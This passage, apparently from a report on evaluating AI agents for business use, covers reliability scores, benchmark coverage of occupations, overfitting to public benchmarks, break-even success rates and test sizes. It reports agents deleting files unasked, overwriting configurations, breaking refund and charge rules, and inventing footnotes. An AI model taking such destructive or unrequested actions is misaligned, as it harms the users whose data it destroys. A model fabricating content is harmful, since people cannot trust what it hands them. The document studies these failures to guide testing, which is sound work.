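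The separate measures support this reply, even though the overall score adds little information beyond accuracy. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Its predictability score was 0.81, slightly lower than the 0.84 it would have earned by stating 80% confidence every time. On CORE-Bench, agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their stated confidence identified failures no better than guessing. As in the READY study, high accuracy does not guarantee that an agent can flag its own mistakes. A buyer who needs an agent to do that should use the discrimination score and ignore the overall reliability score.

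### How rare severe errors disappear

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time but do very different amounts of harm when they fail. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix. The other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

Severe errors can also be too rare to move the average. In *APEX-Agents*, agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs (0.12%), although they were never asked to. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those runs, or 0.55% of its own total. Even if all 21 had been counted as passes, failing them for the deletions would have lowered its score by only about half a point, from 23.0% to 22.5%, which is less than the score's 3.2-point margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 deleted no files, but a buyer comparing only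 success rates would not see that difference.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate requirement that high scores on other dimensions cannot offset. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85.

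The safety score is also an average, so it can hide the same problem. An agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, and so does an agent with violations of the highest severity in 2.5% of tasks (1 − 0.025 × 1). A company choosing between them needs the number of violations at each level of severity, and has to decide for itself whether deleting a database is only four times as bad as a minor violation.

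The newest models in the study broke rules less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. But agents with nearly equal accuracy still differed widely in how often they broke rules. Three agents on the leaderboard with accuracies of 79.0%, 79.1% and 80.0% broke at least one rule in about 6%, 3% and 1% of tasks, respectively.

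## Do scores carry over to work outside the benchmark?

Averages, domain scores and reliability scores all come from test tasks, but a company gives its agent other work. People who trust a single score expect it to carry over to untested fields, and those who prefer domain scores expect a result on 23 purchasing tasks to hold for a company's own purchases. Even a READY test is useful only if later cases resemble the test cases.

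### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks and had a language model match each one to fields of work and skills in O\*NET. Two people also matched 90 of the tasks, and their agreement with the model was about 90%.

The 43 benchmarks together reached 56.5% of the fields, but this figure makes their coverage look broader than it is. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/23, so they appear to count job families, and a family counts as covered if even one task falls in it. By this measure, the benchmarks together cover 13 of the 23 families. GDPval alone covers 11, and SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs, covers three.

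*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, places 8,622 of the 19,179 matches (45%) in computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management had 1.4% of the matches, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 70% of the work in each of these fields is digital. They think benchmark developers favour work that is easy to describe and check.

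The benchmarks covered a larger share of skills (85.4%) than of fields, because very different jobs share activities such as gathering information. This gives some reason to expect scores to carry over between fields. However, the benchmarks mostly tested two skills, getting information and working with computers, and few tasks involved dealing with other people.

A stricter count comes from Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks that leading models had not yet mastered, and counted an O\*NET task as covered if at least five test items matched it. Only 924 of 18,797 tasks passed, and 208 of 923 occupations had at least one such task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage varies greatly between job families:

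| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Sales | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Some of the uncovered occupations involve physical work that an office agent couldn't do. Ten of the 22 families, including construction, production and food preparation, contain only 15 of the 208 covered occupations. The other 12 consist mostly of office, professional and sales work, and the benchmarks cover 193 of their 541 occupations, or 36%.

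Even the 208 covered occupations are mostly untested, with an average of 4.4 covered tasks each, while the average O\*NET list has about 20. A score based on five test items is also imprecise. For an agent that would pass half of such items in the long run, the standard error is 22 percentage points.

Within law, the benchmarks cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of the tasks done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. A high score in "law" is therefore weak evidence that an agent can prepare court paperwork.

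Mercor calls its results provisional. It worked from an incomplete list of benchmarks, capped the number per job family, and left out tests that models already pass, all of which can make coverage look lower than it is. The list of tasks it measures against is also incomplete, which can make coverage look higher than it is. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a Stanford project interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET, about 13 per occupation.

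Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around O\*NET or shares of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That is reasonable for tracking the progress of the best models, but it doesn't help an insurance company find out whether an agent can handle claims.

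### Agents' Last Exam

The broadest attempt to fill these gaps is *Agents' Last Exam*, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released in June. They grouped occupations that use similar software into 55 fields and left out sectors whose main work isn't digital. When they sorted the tasks from 16 earlier benchmarks into these fields, 13 fields had none.

The benchmark has tasks in all 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. An agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and a program compares its output with the expert's or checks it against a rubric. The 1,490 tasks average 27 per field, and the standard error of a score based on 27 tasks could be as high as 9.6 points. Of all the tasks, 323 were still waiting for a final quality check.

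Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On other computer work, it scored below 50% on the easiest tier of tasks, more than 30 points lower, and below 10% on the hardest. It was still the best combination of model and scaffold. Across the common combinations, the average pass rate on the hardest tier was under 1%.

Sun and colleagues write that passing the exam would show that an agent is ready for sustained work in a profession, but their rules for choosing tasks limit that claim. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. A game studio needs original games more than copies, so a pass would show only that the agent can do the easily checked part of the studio's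 work.

Only 150 of the tasks are public. Sun and colleagues keep the rest private so that developers can't train models on them, and they plan to rotate tasks between the two groups.

### New tasks of the same kind

A model can do well on a published test without being able to do similar work. Roig cites a trial in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming contest problems published before September 5, 2021, but none published later. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped using the benchmark because some of the benchmark's content had leaked into training data and some of its checks were flawed.

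GDPval, in which experts compare AI work with a professional's, may have a similar problem. OpenAI has published 220 of its tasks, and Mercor has made an extended version with private tasks. Five models scored much lower on it:

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's private version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
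| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 came last on the public tasks and first on the private version. The other four scored within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks, so their order there meant little.

The scores could have fallen because of overfitting, meaning that developers trained or tuned their models on the public tasks or close imitations of them. Mercor's tasks could also be harder. If they were harder by the same amount for every model, the S-shaped curve from Epoch AI's index implies that every score would fall by the same amount in log-odds. Fable 5 fell from 78.6% to 65.3%, or 0.67 in log-odds. The same fall would put the other four models at 74% to 76%, but they scored 58% to 63%, so equal extra difficulty can't explain all the results.

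This makes overfitting plausible, but the argument depends on one model. Fable 5 may have scored unusually low on the public tasks for a minor reason, such as trouble with a file format that is rare in the private tasks. The other models' scores all fell by 23 to 27 points, which harder private tasks could explain as easily as overfitting.

Two further tests would help separate the explanations. Professionals could do both sets of tasks, which would show whether people also find the private ones harder. Mercor could test a model that its developer finished before GDPval came out in October 2025. Such a model can't have trained on the public tasks, so a much lower score on the private tasks would suggest that they are harder.

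The grading adds some uncertainty. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, an AI judge marks the public tasks, so these scores differ in kind from the win rates over professionals that OpenAI reports. Another Mercor page lists the highest public score as 79.9%, but the table gives 86.0%.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes a business that sells evaluations and training data to AI developers and other companies. Mercor's market grows if buyers distrust public benchmarks or believe that most occupations have no good test. Outsiders also can't inspect its private tasks. Still, under either explanation, a company that took a public score of 85% as a forecast for similar tasks could have been wrong by 25 points.

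### From test tasks to paid projects

Even a new test task is tidier than most work. Brand and Burnham reviewed three benchmarks of economically valuable work in February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Source | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them harder with help from language models | Freelancers had already done them for clients |
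| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In all three benchmarks, the agent gets one request and hands in one result. It can't ask the client what they meant or show them a draft, and it doesn't have to follow a company's wider policies. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the task needs. *APEX-Agents* adds irrelevant and duplicate files, although Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how realistic the extra files are.

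The setup of a test can also make agents look worse than they are. Projects in the Remote Labor Index include 3D animations and interior designs, but in one of the scaffolds agents couldn't use Photoshop and had to use a weaker substitute. The first round of tests had a one-hour limit, though the projects take people 29 hours on average. The testers later extended the limit and installed more software.

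The Remote Labor Index is the closest of the three to paid work. Its projects are ones that clients had paid freelancers to do, typically for about $600, and experts judge whether the agent's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

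Some of this rise may come from better software and longer time limits. But 230 of the 240 projects are private, so developers can't easily have trained on the answers, and an increase this large is good evidence that agents improved at this kind of work. A low score can also go out of date quickly. In February, a design agency could reasonably have decided from the 4% score that agents were useless for its projects, but by November it would have needed to reconsider.

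The 41.3% applies to projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it is weak evidence about bookkeeping or contract work. Even for design, an agency would have to find and redo the 59% of projects that fell short.

Agents can also beat people on test tasks without changing a profession much. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, had 12 junior accountants do simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took 30 minutes to three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Yet Barton notes that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth. The comparison used four well-defined tasks, but an accountant's job also includes working out what a client needs and chasing missing records.

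### Work inside two AI organisations

A more direct way to test whether scores carry over is to give agents work that somebody needs done. A researcher did this with three tasks from their own job for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). GPT-5.2 had already matched professionals on GDPval, but the agents in this trial did not produce work the researcher could use.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code made a working site, but it lacked a feature for comparing settings, and many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's. For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, the researcher would still rather have started over. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.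 ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text to one of them but made up the footnotes.

The copying job takes a person about two hours, much less than the average GDPval task, so how long a task takes a person was a poor guide to whether an agent could do it. The trial was small and informal, and the researcher spent at most an hour getting the agents to do each task. Newer models might manage all three tasks. But in Hong's larger trial at the end of 2026, even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

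OpenAI has published results from a much larger body of its own work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

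Watching training runs and writing serving code are both technical work at OpenAI, which builds its own agents. A benchmark might well put them in the same domain, but agents' success rates on them are 54 points apart. A manager there who planned around the 46% figure would underestimate agents at watching training runs and greatly overestimate them at writing serving code.

These figures cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. If researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to finish, the success rate across all their work would be lower. They may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress.

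### Routine office tasks

General indexes are more likely to predict how well a model does simple work than how well it does research. Roig's study for the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza tested this by having models answer 19 kinds of question involving files, text, spreadsheets and databases, such as how many orders in one region exceeded a certain amount. The test software changed the numbers and files each time, so no model could have memorised the answers.

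Roig concludes that the Artificial Analysis index is an unreliable predictor of this kind of work, but the published scores suggest that this is too harsh. Across the 24 models on both lists, the rank correlation is 0.56, and two models cause much of the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Haiku came second on the office tasks but second to last on the index, where its score was only an estimate. Llama 3.1 70B also did far better on the tasks than on the index. Without these two, the correlation would be 0.86, but removing the worst misses after seeing the results makes the index look more reliable than it is.

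The index was less useful for predicting a model's absolute success rate. Four models scored 23 on the index, but their success rates on the office tasks ranged from 49% to 73%. The average on the office tasks also hid large differences between types of task. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 14B answered nearly every file-handling question correctly but got only one of 720 attempts at the spreadsheet questions right.

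Small changes to the task mattered as much as the choice of model. When Roig gave a database column a clearer name and told the models to inspect the database's structure first, average success on the question about orders rose from 65% to 98%. Similar changes to a harder question lowered the leading model's success rate by 4 to 16 points in all three of its setups, partly because it began to capitalise values it had previously copied correctly.

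A company's databases have their own column names, and its staff write their own instructions. An agent could therefore score far above or below its benchmark result on the same kind of task for reasons unrelated to its general ability. Roig tested mostly open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest current agents may be less sensitive to such details.

### Predicting an untested job

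The AlphaEval results allow a rough estimate of how far a company could be wrong if it used an average to predict an untested job. The best agent's six domain scores have a mean of 64.4 and a standard deviation of 17.8 points. If the new job were a seventh domain drawn at random from the same population, and scores followed a normal distribution, its score should fall in this range:

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/6)

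With six domains, t is 2.57 for a 95% range and 1.48 for an 80% range. The 95% range runs from 15 to the maximum of 100, and the 80% range from 36 to 93. Both ranges include scores at which a company would happily use an agent and scores at which it would reject one.

More test tasks in the same six domains would hardly narrow the range, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between domains. Results from other agents on the new job would narrow it much more. Zhu's test had such results, and its typical error of about 7 points gives a 95% range of roughly 14 points either way.

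The calculation may also be too optimistic, because benchmark developers tend to choose work with clear instructions and checkable results. The work they leave out is more likely to involve vague requests, other people, or software that a test can't easily reproduce.

An insurer that finds no benchmark for its claims work can still use a general index to choose a few agents to try. But it needs results on claims like its own to forecast how many an agent will get right.

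## How good is good enough, and how much testing would show it?

A company that can forecast how many cases an agent will get right still has to decide whether that number is high enough. No benchmark can settle this for every buyer, because it depends on how much a correct result is worth and how much damage a mistake does.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a correct result is worth v, running the agent and checking its work costs c per case, and an error that nobody catches causes a loss of L. If the agent is right with probability p and all its errors slip through, the average gain per case is

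gain = p × v − (1 − p) × L − c

The gain is zero at the break-even success rate, p\*:

p\* = (c + L) / (v + L)

With v at $50 and c at $5, the formulas give:

| Loss from an undetected error | Break-even success rate | Gain per case at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $35 |
| $50 | 55% | $25 |
| $175 | 80% | $0 |
| $500 | 92% | −$65 |
| $2,000 | 98% | −$365 |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is therefore worth using where an undetected error costs $50, but not where it costs $2,000. The formula requires the share of results that the company can use, so a rubric average that gives credit for unfinished work can't be used in its place.

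The break-even rate also depends on the number of cases, because the set-up cost is spread across them. Spreading $100,000 over 10,000 cases adds $10 to c, which raises the break-even rate from 55% to 65% when L is $50. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) does a similar calculation in hours of staff time. With the same set-up cost, other costs of $100 per job and staff at $150 an hour, the AI has to save more than 67 hours per job if there are ten jobs, but 14 if there are 50.

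Checking an agent's work can greatly lower the success rate it needs. If a check catches nine in ten errors, the average loss per error falls from $2,000 to $200. Even if the check triples c to $15, the break-even rate falls from 98% to 86%. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking determines whether a tool saves money. A tool that copies fields out of documents can save money even if people review all its output, but a tool for judgement-heavy work usually can't.

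A similar formula shows whether an extra check is worth its cost. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares two set-ups of an agent by their costs, verified successes and false passes, which are failures accepted as successes. If a check adds $2 per case and cuts false passes from 10% to 6% of cases without changing the number of successes, it pays for itself when a false pass costs more than $2 / 0.04 = $50.

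L is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. If 99% of undetected errors cost $50 and 1% cost $100,000, the average is about $1,050 and the break-even rate is 96%, compared with 55% without the disasters. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) observes that the benefits of automation build gradually while its failures can be sudden and hard to reverse, so people who evaluate it tend to look at the worst case. A company that has never seen a disaster may have little idea what L is, so it should calculate the break-even rate for several values.

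### Parity with current staff

The break-even rate compares using the agent with leaving the work undone. If people already do the work, the agent has to beat them instead. Suppose they are right with probability q and cost w per case. The agent is the better choice if

p > q − (w − c) / (v + L)

The last term is the accuracy that a company can afford to give up in return for lower costs. If staff are right 95% of the time and cost $25 per case, the two comparisons give different thresholds:

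| Comparison | Undetected error costs $50 | Undetected error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than leaving the work undone | 55% | 98% |
| Better than current staff | 75% | 94% |

When errors are cheap, an agent can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the staff and still be the better choice. An agent with 60% accuracy would be worth using for work that nobody does now, but it shouldn't replace anyone. When errors are expensive, the savings on wages matter little, and the agent's accuracy has to be within about one percentage point of the staff's.

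In the expensive case, even the staff fall short of 98%, so a company would drop the work if it could. If the law requires the work, the relevant threshold is 94%, and insisting on 98% would keep a worse process in place.

Setting a parity threshold requires a human success rate on the same cases, which few benchmarks measure. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal value, because the agent's errors may be more harmful or harder to spot. In that case, the agent needs an L higher than the human success rate.

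### Fixed bars

The simplest threshold is one number for everyone. IBM Research set one for AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents help maintain industrial equipment such as data-centre chillers. Its article *AssetOpsBench* (2026) calls 85 points "the threshold for deployment readiness" and reports that no model reached it. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 72.4. All the models listed are old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

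The article doesn't explain why the bar is 85. If v is $50 and c is $5, a required success rate of 85% would be right if an undetected error cost $250. A wrong summary of old work orders might cost less than that, and a missed chiller fault might cost far more. The benchmark also grades runs on six criteria, including clarity and hallucination, so a score of 85 doesn't necessarily mean that 85% of the jobs were done correctly.

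Other proposals let the company set the number. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives a pass^k rate of 95% as an example. To reach that with four runs, an agent that is equally reliable on every case needs a success rate of 98.7% per run. The paper sets separate, absolute limits for safety.

Cho and Sun's method requires an error tolerance, which a company can set using the break-even formula as 1 − p\*, the highest error rate it can tolerate. The 5% tolerance in their test would suit a company with v at $50 and c at $5 if an undetected error cost no more than $850.

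### Intended use in regulation

Regulators also tie performance to a particular use. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have a level of accuracy appropriate to their intended purpose, but it sets no single figure. Providers must state the accuracy levels, and how they measured them, in the instructions for use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications but not ordinary purchasing, so the same agent could face these duties when it screens résumés but not when it makes purchases. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so providers need to check which dates apply.

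The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including AI software, for a stated intended use. Evidence that a program helps radiologists decide which scans to read first would not show that it can diagnose patients on its own. A maker that wants to sell it for diagnosis generally needs a new review.

### Why thresholds move

Lu and colleagues had to keep revising the rubrics because AlphaEval's partner companies kept raising their standards. The researchers attribute the rising standards to better agents and changing business priorities.

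One reason may be that, under the break-even formula, a lower price for reports raises the success rate an agent needs. If good agents become common and the price of an ordinary report falls from $50 to $30, the break-even rate rises from 55% to 69% when L is $50. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would become unprofitable even though its success rate hadn't changed.

Cheaper agents lower the break-even rate, but not by much when errors are expensive. Cutting c from $5 to $1 lowers the rate from 55% to 51% when L is $50, but by only 0.2 points when L is $2,000. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, companies will be tempted to skip the checks and let hidden risks build up. Skipping a check saves money immediately, while the errors it would have caught may not surface for months.

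### What a perfect score shows

Once a company has a threshold, it needs enough test cases to show that the agent meets it. Suppose an agent passes all of its n test cases. If its true success rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is pⁿ. Rates that would make a perfect score very unlikely can be ruled out. At 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the lowest rate still compatible with the result is

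lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

Three of AlphaEval's domains have 11 tasks each. If an agent passes all 11 tasks in one of these domains, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 76%, so it could still fail nearly one case in four. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take at least 299 cases without a failure (log 0.05 / log 0.99, rounded up).

Each failure makes the test longer. These are the numbers of cases needed at 95% confidence:

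| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A company has to set the length of the test in advance. If it adds cases after each failure until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Accepting a lower confidence level shortens the test. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%.

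Many tests compare the observed score with the threshold without accounting for uncertainty. An agent that passed 10 of 11 cases would score 91%, above a threshold of 85%, but its lower confidence limit would be 64%. *AgentAssay* (2026), like READY, passes an agent only if that limit reaches the threshold. The paper proves that this rule caps the chance of passing an agent whose true score is below the threshold.

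The number of cases a company needs also depends on how far the agent is above the threshold. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the company needs about 25 cases to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the agent beats the 55% break-even rate. It needs about 440 to have the same chance of showing that the agent beats the 75% needed to replace the staff. A short trial can be enough when the margin is large, but when the margin is small, testing may cost more than it is worth.

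### When the test cases differ from the work

All these numbers hold only if the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as the real work. If an agent passes 299 routine orders, the company has good evidence that it can handle routine orders. But if 5% of real orders contain conflicting requirements and the agent fails all of them, its true success rate is at most 95%.

A company that knows its real mix of cases can reweight the test results to match, as it can with domain scores. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does this for classes of operating conditions, after estimating how often each occurs. Reweighting can't show how an agent performs on a class that has no test cases.

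Testing similar cases provides less evidence than testing the same number of independent ones. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* counts variants of one case as a single family. With no failures in twelve independent families, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, however many variants each family contains. Chatrath and colleagues don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases. They also group cases from the same patient, customer or site when calculating uncertainty.

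An agent's performance can depend heavily on the type of case. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, also reports tests of agents on other equipment and data. The agents completed 26.7% of 15 tasks on compressor faults, but did almost perfectly on 42 tasks based on a company's work orders. A maintenance department that tested them only on the work orders would not have found out how poorly they handled compressor faults.

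A competition on the same benchmark tested entries on 11 public tasks and then on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that the leading entry for carrying out plans fell from 72.73 on the public tasks to 45.45 on the hidden ones, while two other entries rose from 45.45 to 63.64. Across 13 entries, the public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of −0.13.

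*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public standing didn't predict hidden performance, but the test was too small to rule out a link. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and the paper calls the result only suggestive. The leader's fall is equivalent to passing eight tasks and then five, a difference with a standard error of about 20 points, and the leader of a small test has usually been lucky. The paper proposes testing directly whether results carry over, for example from chillers to hydraulic pumps, or from the original requests to reworded ones.

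### Errors too rare to test for

Testing alone can't rule out very rare failures. When the number of runs, n, is large, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect score is about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate no higher than one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

If an agent makes a $100,000 mistake in one case out of 500, a company needs about 1,500 test cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. With 300 test cases, the company would more likely than not see none.

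A company can make some of these errors impossible instead of trying to measure them, since an agent that has obeyed a rule many times may still break it. If the payment system refuses any order above $2,000, the agent can't place a $100,000 one, whatever its success rate. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* recommends enforcing permissions and separate approvals in the surrounding software, then testing those controls with deliberate attacks and faults.

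### The cost of waiting

Strict thresholds also cost money, because the company keeps using the old process while it waits for an agent that passes. In the earlier example of compulsory work, staff are right 95% of the time and an undetected error costs $2,000. An agent that is right 96% of the time would fail a 98% threshold. At 10,000 cases a year, rejecting it would mean 100 more errors and $200,000 more in running costs.

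The test can be too strict even if the threshold is right. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% exceeds a 99% requirement, but a company that demands no failures in 299 cases would have about a 78% chance of rejecting it.

These are good reasons to choose the threshold carefully and to allow some failures in a longer test. They don't justify skipping the test, because the company doesn't yet know whether its agent is right 96% of the time or 80%. A staged trial lets it find out while limiting the damage:

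1. The agent works on real incoming cases, but the staff do them as usual and the company uses only their results.
2. The agent's results go out after a person approves each one.
3. The agent handles cases with a low cost of error alone, and people check a random sample.
4. The company adds riskier cases as evidence about them accumulates, and keeps checking a sample.

Some useful checks can come before the first stage. *The Checking Problem* recommends running the same input three times and confirming that the passages an agent cites exist. Both checks take almost no effort, and a pilot that only tests whether answers are correct would leave them out.

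A long first stage is worth its cost if errors are expensive, but hard to justify if they are cheap. Suppose a company has 100 orders a week and runs the first stage for three weeks. If the agent turns out to be as accurate as the staff, the delay has cost $6,000 in lost savings and $1,500 for running the agent, or $7,500 in total. If the agent is right only 80% of the time, using it alone for those three weeks would have caused 45 more errors than the staff make. After accounting for the savings, the company would have been about $86,000 worse off if each error cost $2,000, but $1,500 better off if each cost $50.

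Staged trials give an agent that isn't ready several chances to pass. If a company runs ten independent tests and each has a 5% chance of passing such an agent, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. A company can avoid this added risk by deciding beforehand how many times it will look at the results and making each test stricter. For a trial with one optional extension, *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* uses a 97.5% interval at both looks instead of a 95% interval.

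Cases from the first stage come from the company's real work, so they are largely representative. But the mix of orders can change later, for instance when new suppliers arrive, so the random checks have to continue. At ten checks a week, it takes six weeks to collect the 59 error-free results that show a success rate of at least 95%. The same checks would reveal a sharp decline sooner. If the agent's success rate dropped to 90%, they would have a 65% chance of finding an error in the first week and an 88% chance within two.
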